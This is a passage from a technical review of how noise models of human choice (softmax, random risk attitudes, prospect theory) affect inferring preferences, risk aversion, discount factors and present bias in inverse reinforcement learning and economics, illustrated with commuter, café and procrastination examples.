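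where a larger λ means smaller shocks. This probability always rises with r. The noise now stands for a fluctuating attitude to risk, as when someone is bolder on some days than on others.

If the only randomness is in r, a modelled person never picks an option that is worse at every level of risk aversion. Real people occasionally do, as the repeated-choice experiments showed. The model therefore needs a second kind of noise to cover plain mistakes, so Apesteguia and Ballester add a tremble, a small fixed probability of making the opposite choice.

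In the 2015 working paper of the same title, Apesteguia and Ballester fitted both models to 7,928 choices that 253 Danish adults had made in an earlier experiment. The estimate of r was 0.66 with the standard model and 0.75 with the random-parameter model. For the most cautious fifth of participants, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87. The gap between the estimates is wider for cautious people, as the theory predicts. But the true values are unknown, so the data can't show which model is right.

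In the standard model, the estimate of the noise parameter β was 0.28 for the whole sample and 129 for the most cautious fifth, though the second figure is very imprecise. β probably had to rise to make up for the shrinking utilities, but an analyst who read it as a measure of rationality would conclude that cautious people hardly ever make mistakes. When Apesteguia and Ballester held β at its value for the whole sample, the estimate of r for the cautious fifth dropped from 1.47 to 0.71.

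### How much monotonicity is reasonable?

In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, Keffert and Schweizer (2024) accept the criticism of the standard model but argue that the monotonicity test is too strict. Suppose one gamble pays 4 or 10, and a riskier one replaces the 10 with an even chance of 9 or 12. An extremely cautious person cares almost only about the worst outcome, which is 4 in both gambles, and so is nearly indifferent between them. With CRRA utility, the preference for the safer gamble appears at r = 4.9, is strongest at r = 6 and then weakens. If people make more mistakes when they care less, the probability of choosing the safer gamble should fall as the preference weakens.

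They measure the strength of a preference by a premium, which is the amount of money that would have to be added to every outcome of the worse option to make it as good as the better one. A model passes their test if the safer option becomes more likely to be chosen whenever a higher r raises this premium. The premium always rises with r when one option is a sure amount, so the standard model still fails in the sure-20 example. The premium in that example is 1.7 at r = 1.5, 3.0 at r = 2 and 4.9 at r = 3.

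Keffert and Schweizer's own model adds the noise to the premiums. It still uses softmax, but applies it to money instead of utility. The table gives the probability of taking the sure 20 under all three models, with noise levels chosen for illustration.

| r | Softmax over utility (β = 100) | Random risk attitude (λ = 2.5) | Softmax over premiums (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
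| 1.5 | 94% | 78% | 70% |
| 2 | 78% | 92% | 82% |
| 3 | 54% | 99% | 92% |

A simpler-looking fix is to apply softmax to certainty equivalents, which are also measured in money. This works when one option is a sure amount, but Keffert and Schweizer show that with CRRA utility it can fail when both options are gambles. It fails for 36 of the 40 pairs in the Danish experiment.

Estimating a separate β for each person also makes the standard model less misleading. When Keffert and Schweizer did this with the Danish data, the standard model's estimates of r mostly agreed with those of the better-behaved models. With one β for everybody, the estimates fell in a narrow range. The standard model is therefore most misleading when an analyst assumes that people differ in caution but not in noise.

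Noise is less of an obstacle to identifying risk preferences if its form is known and doesn't depend on the utility scale. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates an agent that picks the better option 60% of the time, no matter how much better it is. The paper's algorithm tentatively identified the agent's risk preference from a list of candidates after about 100 choices.

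### Risk over several steps

In a one-step problem, an analyst can build caution into the reward function by using the utility of money as the reward. In a longer problem, this may be impossible, because people care about the risk to their total payoff and an MDP adds up rewards one step at a time.

*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) gives an example in which someone reaches the same state with either nothing or €1,000 in their wallet. They can then take €50 for sure or gamble on getting €150 or nothing. Most people would presumably gamble only if they had the €1,000. Someone with r = 1 does this if the odds are even. But if the state doesn't include the wallet, the observer sees the same person play safe on some occasions and gamble on others, which looks like noise.

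*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that rewards that depend only on the current step cannot express any of the standard risk-averse utility functions of total reward, including constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). Adding past earnings to the state solves this problem, but the number of states can then grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Lazzati and Metelli instead represent what a person is trying to do with a reward function, and their attitude to risk with a separate utility function over total reward. If the outcome of every action is certain, the utility function doesn't affect behaviour. An observer therefore can't learn from such tasks how cautious a person is, and a model that fits them perfectly may still fail on tasks that involve risk.

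### Prospect theory in models of people

Expected utility with a curved utility function still assumes that people weigh probabilities correctly. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, drops this assumption. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more:

value of gaining x = x^a

value of losing x = −k × x^b

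They also replace each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, k is 2.25, and a 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 11%. (With more than two outcomes, the weights apply to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of losing at least 100.)

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compared this theory with softmax over expected reward. In one experiment, participants imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost them $500, and stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was better on average, but most participants stopped.

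In the other experiment, participants stacked cups alongside a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it earned 21 points on average. Most participants chose the stable tower (84% online and 75% in the laboratory).

Kwon and colleagues scored the models by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual ones, so lower scores are better. For the online cup task, prospect theory scored −8.7, which corresponds to an error of about one percentage point. Softmax scored −1.3, close to the −1.4 that a 50–50 prediction would score. People preferred the option with the lower average, and softmax can't give that option a probability above 50%, so its best fit was close to 50–50. In the driving task, prospect theory averaged −5.7 and softmax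 −3.3, and the whole difference came from the low-risk condition. When the light was 95% likely to turn red, stopping was optimal and the two models did equally well.

These numbers are weaker evidence for prospect theory than they appear. Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to the choices and then measured how well it reproduced those same choices, which favours the model with more adjustable parameters. They also compared prospect theory only with a risk-neutral model. In the cup task, anyone with CRRA utility and r above 0.03 prefers the stable tower, so even slight risk aversion would explain the majority's choice without distorted probabilities. The experiments do show that a model of people needs to include attitudes to risk when the options' averages are close. In the driving task, participants chose the better option in 93% of trials when the averages were far apart, so softmax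 should be adequate in such cases.

In this task, a robot that predicted people would avoid the unstable tower could keep out of their way, and participants finished more efficiently with it than with one that modelled them as noisily optimal.

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how attitudes to risk affect inferred rewards. They simulated people comparing the actions of a robot moving through a crowd, where collisions are rare but serious. When these people followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed expected utility kept choosing worse actions even as it received more comparisons, while a learner that assumed prospect theory steadily improved. When they followed expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better, because the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters made learning less efficient. Tung and colleagues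 suggest that the expected-utility learner accounts for caution by distorting the reward, for instance by exaggerating how bad a collision is. They have not yet tested this with real people.

### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

Risk causes a different problem when people compare examples of behaviour after the outcome is known. Developers often assume that people prefer the example with the higher total reward. On this assumption, a winning lottery ticket counts as a good purchase.

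*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a small MDP. A safe action gives 0. A risky action wins some amount half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The risky action is optimal if the win is 11, because it is then worth 0.5 on average, but the safe action is optimal if the win is 9, because the risky one is then worth −0.5. Someone who compares total rewards without error ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so even infinitely many comparisons would not reveal which action is optimal.

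Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the value of the chosen action falls short of the best available:

regret = V(s) − Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of the best action in that state. With a win of 11, the risky action has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. With a win of 9, the figures are reversed. The person's answers therefore show which action is optimal even if they never make a mistake.

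Noise can make the total-reward model work, because the error rate then depends on how much better one option is than the other. At β = 0.1, people would prefer the win to the safe outcome 75% of the time if the win is worth 11 and 71% of the time if it is worth 9. At β = 1, they would prefer the win more than 99.98% of the time in both cases, and the difference between the two rates would be almost impossible to detect. The method also works only if the noise has exactly the assumed shape.

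Knox and colleagues found that, in a delivery game, regret predicted people's comparisons better than total reward did. But every action in that game had a fixed outcome, so the experiment did not test whether people overlook good and bad luck. The regret model also requires people to recognise the optimal action, and it judges actions by their average outcomes, so it cannot represent caution. If someone judged the safe action better even with a win of 11, the model would estimate that the win was worth less than 10.

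### Choices and valuations

Observers can also measure attitudes to risk by asking people what sure amount is as good as a given gamble. Since the 1970s, experiments have found that people choose safer options more often than these valuations imply. Many psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences and instead construct preferences when asked. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of the gap between choices and valuations could come from noise alone.

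In their model, each person has one true value for a gamble, and choices and valuations add different amounts of noise to it. Suppose someone values the gamble on 10 or 40 at 18, so they prefer a sure 20. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 in choices and 2 in valuations, they take the sure 20 in 60% of choices, but 84% of their valuations fall below 20. Noise alone can cause a disagreement this large, but if it is symmetric around zero, it can't put the two figures on opposite sides of 50%. Under that assumption, a person who takes the sure 20 in 60% of choices but values the gamble below 20 only 40% of the time must have different preferences in the two tasks. If the noise can be lopsided, this no longer follows, because noise alone could produce any pair of figures.

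Choices and valuations can disagree more in a group than in one person. Suppose half the people prefer the sure amount, always choose it, and value it above the gamble half the time. The other half prefer the gamble, choose at random, and always value the gamble higher. Then 75% of choices favour the sure amount but only 25% of valuations do, although everyone's preferences are stable. With symmetric noise, the largest possible gap is 50 percentage points. If tastes are also spread symmetrically across people and are unrelated to noise, the two percentages must again fall on the same side of 50%.

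O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these limits to 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 72% of the first set and 80% of the second. Yet even assuming symmetric tastes, they could reject stable preferences in only 20% and 12% of the experiments, so noise could explain most of the apparent inconsistency.

That result partly reflects a weak test. The newer experiments recorded choices and valuations from the same people, which allows a stronger test if tastes and noise are normally distributed. Using this test, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable average preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. The valuations were noticeably skewed, so the assumption of normality may explain some of these rejections.

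The differences had no consistent direction overall. People tended to be more cautious in choices when they compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, and more cautious in valuations when the gamble had three outcomes. Choices varied about twice as much as valuations. If preferences are stable, the extra variation is noise, and a noise level estimated from choices would be too high for predicting valuations.

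## If the noise model is right, what can be learned about preferences?

Suppose a person really chooses by softmax, and an observer has watched them long enough to know their policy exactly. The observer still can't work out the person's reward function, because many reward functions lead to the same policy. Some differ only in scale, while others differ in how they divide an action's appeal between its immediate reward and what it leads to.

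### The scale of reward

Suppose a commuter drives on 70% of mornings and takes the train on 30%. Under softmax, the log odds of driving equal β times the gap in value between the two options. Here the log odds are log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so driving could be better by 0.85 points if β = 1, or by 0.085 points if β = 10. Pitis pointed out that only the product of β and the reward is identifiable, meaning that the data determine it uniquely. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting β to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

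Some predictions don't depend on the scale of the rewards. If the commuter starts paying more attention and β doubles, the share of driving rises from 70% to 84%, whether β was 1 or 10. But a toll equivalent to half a point of reward would reduce the share from 70% to 59% if β was 1, and to less than 2% if β was 10. To predict the toll's effect, the observer needs to know what one of the rewards is worth in some outside unit, as Rust did with the price of an engine. Even then, the observer can't compare the strength of different people's preferences, since a dollar may matter more to one person than to another. Two commuters who both drive 70% of the time may care about the choice to very different degrees, and pooling their choices causes further problems if they differ in β.

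### Immediate reward and future value

In the maximum causal entropy model, the probability of an action is exp(βQ(s, a)) divided by exp(βV(s)), where Q and V are the soft values. Taking logarithms gives

Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s)

The soft Bellman equations also require Q(s, a) to equal R(s, a) plus γ times the average value of the next state. Combining the two gives the reward:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × the average of V(s′) over possible next states s′

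An observer who knows β, γ and all the transition probabilities still can't determine V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any function V gives a reward consistent with the observed policy. If we choose any V and define R by the formula, the soft value of a state is (1/β) times the log of the sum of π(a | s) exp(βV(s)) over all actions. This equals V(s) because the probabilities add up to one, so V satisfies the soft Bellman equations for this reward. When γ is below 1, these equations have only one solution, so a person with this reward follows exactly the observed policy.

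The observer is therefore missing one number for each state. The commuter's problem has five rewards, one each for driving, walking to the station, and taking the express, the slow train or the bus. The observer learns only two probabilities from the commuter's behaviour: how often they drive and how often they pick the slow train over the bus. That leaves three unknowns, one for home, one for the station with an express and one for the station without.

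Any two reward functions that fit the same policy differ by

Φ(s) − γ × the average of Φ(s′)

for some function Φ of the state. Researchers call this change potential shaping. It charges the person Φ for entering a state and refunds the charge when they act there. Kang gives a short proof that it leaves softmax behaviour alone: all action values in a state move by the same amount, and softmax depends only on the gaps between them.

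For example, suppose the charge is four points for arriving at a station without an express. This happens half the time, so the walk's average reward falls by two points, from −1 to −3. The refund raises the reward for the slow train from 1 to 5 and for the bus from 0 to 4. The commuter now appears to hate the walk and enjoy slow public transport, but behaves exactly as before.

### Which predictions survive?

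The table shows four reward functions that produce the same commuter behaviour at β = 1. It uses γ = 1, which works here because every journey ends. The last three columns give the share of mornings on which the commuter leaves for the station: now, after the bus company withdraws the bus, and after the railway starts running the express on 90% of mornings instead of 50%.

| Reward function | Drive | Walk | Express | Slow train | Bus | Now | No bus | Express on 90% |
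|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 30% | 27% | 46% |
| Shaped | 2 | −3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 30% | 27% | 15% |
| Logarithm of the policy | −0.36 | −1.20 | 0 | −0.31 | −1.31 | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Driving, express and bus set to 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30% | 27% | 20% |

All four give the same prediction about the withdrawal of the bus. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, provided that the starting point, transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. An observer can therefore identify the difference in value between two policies, and how a person would adapt to having fewer options. For these purposes, the observer can use the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities as the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues base their statistical method on this shortcut, which lets them put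 confidence intervals on such predictions without recovering the true reward.

The four reward functions give different predictions for the new timetable, even on whether it would attract passengers. Under the shaped reward, a station without an express is worth 5.31 points and one with an express only 3, so a more reliable express lowers the expected value of going to the station. Predictions for a different discount factor can fail in the same way, and so can comparisons between starting points, such as how much better off the commuter would be if they woke up next to the station.

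The shaped reward goes wrong because it subtracts two extra points for the walk, whatever the commuter finds at the station. If it subtracted four points only on mornings without an express, the model would predict 46%, as it does with the original reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form preserves optimal behaviour in every environment. Skalse and Abate argue that a full analysis has to let rewards depend on where an action leads, which Cao and colleagues don't do. Someone who has seen the commuter's choices under only one timetable can't tell whether the commuter dislikes walking or missing the express.

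### Softmax over optimal values

If the person chooses by softmax over optimal values, the same derivation works with the maximum in place of the log-sum-exp:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log (π(a | s) / the probability of the likeliest action in s) + V(s) − γ × the average of V(s′)

V is again arbitrary, so there is still one unknown per state. But the same behaviour implies different rewards under the two models. Suppose the observer knows every reward except the walk's. If the commuter drives 70% of the time, the inferred reward for the walk is −1 under the maximum causal entropy model and −0.84 under softmax over optimal values, which adds no value for having a choice at the station.

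Both models fit the policy exactly, but their predictions differ if the bus is removed. The maximum causal entropy model predicts that driving will rise from 70% to 73%. Softmax over optimal values predicts no change, because the bus was never the best option. An observer who doesn't know how the person plans is left with more possible preferences than either model alone would allow.

### The discount factor and the shocks

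Economists had found much of this earlier. Rust stated in 1994 that models of this kind are generally not identifiable, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what the data leave undetermined. An analyst can freely choose the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future utility of one reference option. For each combination of these choices, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the data.

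Because the discount factor can be chosen freely, a person who plans ahead can look exactly like one who ignores the future, a result that Magnac and Thesmar credit to Charles Manski. For example, with the rewards in the third row of the table, every state has a soft value of zero, so a commuter with γ = 0 would behave just like the planner in the first row. Because of this ambiguity, Rust had to restrict the cost function to test whether Zurcher planned ahead.

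The distribution of shocks matters most for rare actions. If someone chooses one of two options 70% of the time, the gap in utility between them is 0.47 standard deviations of the difference in shocks when the shocks are Gumbel, and 0.52 when they are normal. If someone chooses the less preferred option only once in a thousand times, the gaps are 3.8 and 3.1. An analyst who assumes Gumbel shocks will therefore infer a stronger dislike of rarely chosen options than one who assumes normal shocks.

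### A perfect fit proves nothing

The formula for R works for any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Suppose the commuter misreads the timetable and, when there is no express, takes the slower bus 90% of the time. The model fits this perfectly by scoring the bus 2.2 points higher than the train. Abbring and Daljord (2020) state in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* that, without restrictions on the rewards, no set of choice probabilities could contradict the model. A good fit is therefore no evidence that people are noisily optimal.

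Analysts nearly always restrict the rewards, for instance to a weighted sum of a few features. The model can then fit badly, but a bad fit doesn't show whether the noise model or the list of features is wrong. Two kinds of test don't need such restrictions. One is Rust's check of whether earlier choices help to predict the next one. The other is to remove an option and see whether people respond as the model predicts.

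### How noise helps

Noise can also reveal how strong a preference is. If a commuter chooses between driving and the train by softmax, their error rate reveals the size of the gap in reward between the two. An optimal commuter who drives every day shows only that driving is at least as good as the train, and the gap could be 0.01 points or 100. As Cao and colleagues point out, a reward function that is the same everywhere would also fit, since it makes every action optimal.

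As with Knox and colleagues' comparisons of total reward, this works only if the errors follow the assumed formula and are common enough to count. At β = 1 and a gap of ten points, the commuter would take the train about once in 22,000 mornings. In any realistic dataset, a gap of ten therefore looks the same as a gap of twenty.

### Fixing some of the rewards

The simplest way to remove the ambiguity is to fix the reward of one action in every state. If that action has a reward of 0, the formula for R turns into an equation for V:

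V(s) = γ × the average of V(s′) after the fixed action − (1/β) log π(fixed action | s)

Kang shows that this has a single solution, which determines all the other rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the idea by letting the analyst instead fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy, perhaps using a separate dataset of recorded rewards.

Kang calls this a normalisation, not a restriction, because the model can still fit any behaviour. But Abbring and Daljord warn that it can change the model's predictions, as the last row of the table shows. Setting driving, the express and the bus to zero makes the express worth less than its absence, so the observer expects a more reliable express to put passengers off. The fixed values need to be right, at least relative to one another. Rust's assumption that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage was reasonable,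 but it would fail if worn-out engines had a lower trade-in value.

A stronger assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, not the action. This doesn't suit the commuter, whose preferences are about how to travel, but it may suit a robot that has to reach a particular place. Cao and colleagues show that many policies fit no reward of this kind, so the data can refute the assumption. If a reward does fit, it is unique up to a constant, provided the actions lead to sufficiently varied states. Adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to distinguish a person's behaviour from a model's, relies on the state-only assumption to separate reward from future value. Kang shows that its guarantee also requires that no action's outcome depend on chance.

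### Learning the discount factor

Most researchers assume a discount factor, such as 0.95. Choices can help researchers estimate it if something affects future rewards but not the immediate reward, which economists call an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord give an example from a study of petrol sales where customers collect points towards a prize. A tank of petrol is equally useful today however many points a customer has. If customers buy more often as they get close to the prize, they must care about the future, and the size of the increase is evidence of how much.

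Magnac and Thesmar proved that one exclusion restriction can determine the discount factor, but their restriction applies to a quantity that already includes some future value. Abbring and Daljord argue that this restriction is hard to justify in practice. If the restriction applies only to the immediate reward, as in the petrol example, several discount factors may fit. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same data equally well. This is possible because a person may respond weakly if they care little about a large future difference or a lot about a small one, and the size of that difference depends on the discount factor.

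The answer is unique in some problems, including those where one action resets the state, as replacing an engine does. For Zurcher, the analyst would still have to assume that two mileages have the same running costs, which Abbring and Daljord consider questionable.

Combining several exclusion restrictions also helps narrow down the discount factor, at least in theory. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 and the other allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. But when they added sampling error, the solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, so no value satisfied both. They recommend reporting a set of possible discount factors rather than a single one. An exclusion restriction does make the model testable, because sometimes no discount factor between 0 and 1 fits.

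These methods assume that people discount by the same factor at every step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves that with other forms of discounting, behaviour may not even reveal which policy would be optimal for the person.

### Watching the same person in different environments

Cao and colleagues prove that observing a person in two environments can be enough to determine their reward up to a constant. The reward must be the same in both environments, and the transition probabilities or discount factors must differ in a sufficiently varied way. If the person behaved perfectly optimally, the observer could not learn the scale of the reward from any number of environments.

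Suppose the railway does start running the express on 90% of mornings, and the commuter now leaves for the station 46% of the time. Only the original reward in the table predicts this. The observer can also now calculate how much more finding an express is worth to the commuter than not finding one. The log-odds of leaving rose by 0.67 when the chance of an express rose by 0.4, so the difference is 0.67/0.4, or about 1.7 points.

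The new timetable still leaves some of the commuter's rewards undetermined. If we add two points to every journey from the station and subtract two from the walk, the commuter behaves the same under both timetables, because the walk always leads to the station. The two timetables don't differ enough to meet the theorem's condition. A second commuter with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.9 would leave for the station on 26% of mornings instead of 30%, and an observer could work out from the size of the drop that arriving there is worth 2.16 points on average. But it is hard to imagine an observer finding two people with identical tastes and different discount factors, and knowing both factors.

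Environments that are too similar also magnify measurement errors. If the chance of an express rose by only one percentage point, the observer would divide the change in log-odds by 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in measuring that change would become an error of 1 in the estimated value of the express.

A known deadline can help identify the reward, as a change of environment can. At the last step, the person has no later choices to consider, so their behaviour reveals differences in immediate reward once the observer allows for any final payoff. Their behaviour at earlier steps then shows how much they value the future. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour before a known deadline can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows the final payoff, and the available actions lead through sufficiently varied sequences of states.

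### Choosing the environments

An observer who can choose the environments may need far fewer observations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses where to collect the next demonstration by searching for environments in which behaviour depends strongly on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

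They tested it on simulated agents. In one experiment, an agent moved through small mazes with three goals, and the algorithm could choose among 100 arrangements of walls. After 20 demonstrations in mazes it chose, the algorithm had learned a reward that worked as well as one learned from 100 demonstrations in mazes used in rotation. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An agent that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding.

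The benefit depends on how the environments differ. Villin and colleagues also trained the algorithm on sets of ten random environments and tested the inferred rewards on 1,000 new ones. Compared with cycling through the training environments, choosing them actively reduced the worst-case loss by 36% when some were near-duplicates and others were unusual, but by only 9% when all of them differed from one another to about the same degree.

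The version that performed best in these tests chose actively from the start, whereas the theoretical guarantee requires an initial period of cycling. The agents were also softmax choosers with a β that the algorithm knew, so the results don't show how well it would work with people. If the assumed β is wrong, the guarantee weakens by an extra error that grows with how far the demonstrator is from optimal under the assumed model. No number of demonstrations can remove the error in a new environment if behaviour there depends on a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

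## Can noise be told apart from ignorance, short-sighted planning and temptation?

Suppose someone goes out for coffee every day and picks the nearer of two cafés 70% of the time. They may prefer the near café and choose noisily. Softmax with β = 1 then implies that the near café is 0.85 points better. Or they may prefer the far café but not know whether it is open unless a colleague tells them, which happens on 30% of days. Both explanations fit the record. If the second is true, an observer who assumes that the person always knows the opening hours gets the preference backwards, and more data of the same kind makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer.

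An observer can separate the two explanations by telling the person every morning that the far café is open. Someone who prefers the near café will still go there on about 70% of days, while someone who lacked the information will switch. If informed people who prefer the far café go there 95% of the time, each visit to it multiplies the odds of the ignorance explanation by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Three visits in a row raise the probability of that explanation from 50% to 97%. If the near café's share instead settles at 40%, the person was both uninformed and noisy, and applying softmax to the informed choices puts the far café 0.41 points ahead.

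The test isn't perfect. The person may take the message as a recommendation, and someone who goes to the near café out of habit may ignore the message without having any false belief.

### Mistaking ignorance for preference

The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give several examples of this mistake. When someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed concludes that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. When someone keeps forgetting their passwords, an observer might infer that they like resetting them.

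Treating systematic errors as noise doesn't correct for them, because the noise term doesn't represent which way people tend to err. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes a graduate student who misjudges how long a paper will take. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. An observer who knows that people usually underestimate can correct for this, but softmax doesn't include that information.

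### Nine days to write a paper

Steinhardt and Evans also work through an example of procrastination, in which Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She loses 1 point on the day she does it and later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. Alice does the task on the ninth day, whereas an optimal planner would do it on the first day if R is large enough and never do it otherwise.

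After six days, an observer who assumes softmax with an unknown noise level is very confident that Alice doesn't care about the task (R < 1). When she finishes it after all, the observer's average estimate of R returns to roughly its starting value.

A reduced version shows why. Suppose R is either 0.5 or 2.5, and Alice either almost never errs or chooses by coin toss, with all four combinations equally likely at first. If she rarely errs, six days of waiting are practically certain when R is 0.5 and practically impossible when R is 2.5. If she tosses a coin, they have a probability of 1/64 whatever R is. After seeing her wait for six days, the observer is 98.5% sure that R is 0.5. Then she works on day nine, which she would practically never do if she rarely erred, whatever R is. The observer concludes that she tosses a coin, and since her tosses don't depend on R, the probability that R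 is 0.5 returns to 50%.

Steinhardt and Evans compare this with an observer who also considers hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away has a weight of 1/(1 + kd). The weight falls steeply at first and then levels off, so preferences can reverse as time passes. With k = 1, someone would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30.

If Alice discounts like this and R is 2.5, working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow looks better, at −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. She puts off the work every day until the ninth, when she works because the only alternative is to give up the reward. Any R between 2 and 3 produces this pattern. An observer who allows for this kind of discounting never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care, because somebody who cares could also wait for six days. If we add discounters who rarely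 err to the reduced version, the observer is only about two-thirds sure after six days that R is 0.5. After the ninth day, the observer is almost certain that R is 2.5.

A softmax observer who considers intermediate noise levels could end up even further from the truth than at the starting point, concluding that Alice doesn't care about the paper and finished it by accident. Someone with R = 0.5 and a β of about 4 works on one day in nine by mistake, and would produce Alice's exact record with a probability of 4.3%. An optimal planner with R = 2.5 has no reason to wait, so softmax makes waiting at most 50% likely each day, and eight days of waiting at most 0.4% likely.

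### Temptation or a busy week?

Alice may also have been perfectly patient. Suppose that one day in ten she has a free afternoon, which the observer can't see, and working then loses her no points. On any other day, working brings 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 points. Waiting one more day brings 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.6 on average, so she waits. There is a 43% chance that she gets no free afternoon in the first eight days, in which case she works on the ninth.

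Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that data on when people finish a task can be consistent with any degree of present bias. They use a common simplification of hyperbolic discounting, in which people multiply everything after today by a present-bias factor, on top of ordinary discounting. A factor of 1 means no bias. They assume that each day's payoff from doing the task is drawn independently from the same distribution. If people foresee their bias either fully or not at all, any pattern in which the daily chance of finishing never falls is consistent with any present-bias factor, given a suitable distribution of payoffs.

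Analysts who assume a convenient payoff distribution can estimate present bias, but the assumption largely determines the estimate. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person with no present bias who had five days to do a task and whose payoffs followed a uniform distribution. They gave the analyst the exact chance of finishing on each day and the true mean and spread of the payoffs. The true present-bias factor was 1, but the estimate was 0.82 if the analyst assumed normal payoffs, 0.76 for logistic and 0.56 for extreme-value. The logistic case corresponds to softmax, since the difference between two independent Gumbel shocks is logistic. The normal and logistic versions fitted so well that the mistake would be hard to detect in real data. In a variant with a present-biased person, the estimates moved further from the truth as the analyst observed more days.

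An observer who adds temptation to a softmax model can wrongly detect it in someone who has none. Heidhues and Strack suggest also asking people each day how much they would pay to be excused from the task. Someone who is waiting for a better day has fewer chances left as the deadline approaches, so the value of waiting drops quickly, whereas for an impatient person it drops more slowly. In their example, five days of answers gave almost no information about the bias. Twenty days were enough to determine it, provided the analyst already knew the ordinary discount factor.

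### Inferring beliefs and temptation together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) considers a person who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop just before reaching it, and goes in. If they had wanted doughnuts from the start, they could have gone to an identical shop closer to home. A naive hyperbolic discounter behaves this way because they don't foresee that the doughnuts will be more tempting up close. A sophisticated discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

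Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to jointly infer how much the person likes each restaurant, which ones they believe are open, how strongly they discount future rewards, whether they foresee their own temptation, and how noisy they are. From the first route, they infer that the person is either very noisy or a naive discounter. A naive discounter must prefer the vegetarian café to the doughnut shop enough to head for it, but not enough to resist the doughnuts. If a noodle shop further along is closed, another explanation for the second route is that the person wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed.

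In another example, the person chooses doughnuts twice and the vegetarian café once. A model without temptation infers that they prefer doughnuts. The full model gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café, and this figure rises if the observer considers high noise less likely beforehand. So the conclusion depends on an assumption about noise, as it did with Alice.

To check these inferences, Evans and colleagues asked people to judge the same routes. Among 120 participants who knew that the walker had accurate information and had previously favoured the vegetarian café, explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it got the highest ratings. Without that background, participants more often suggested false beliefs or simple preferences, and the model also ranked these explanations above temptation. For the three-choice example, 54% of 50 participants thought the person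 preferred the café, but with a margin of error of 7 points, this doesn't show that most people would agree.

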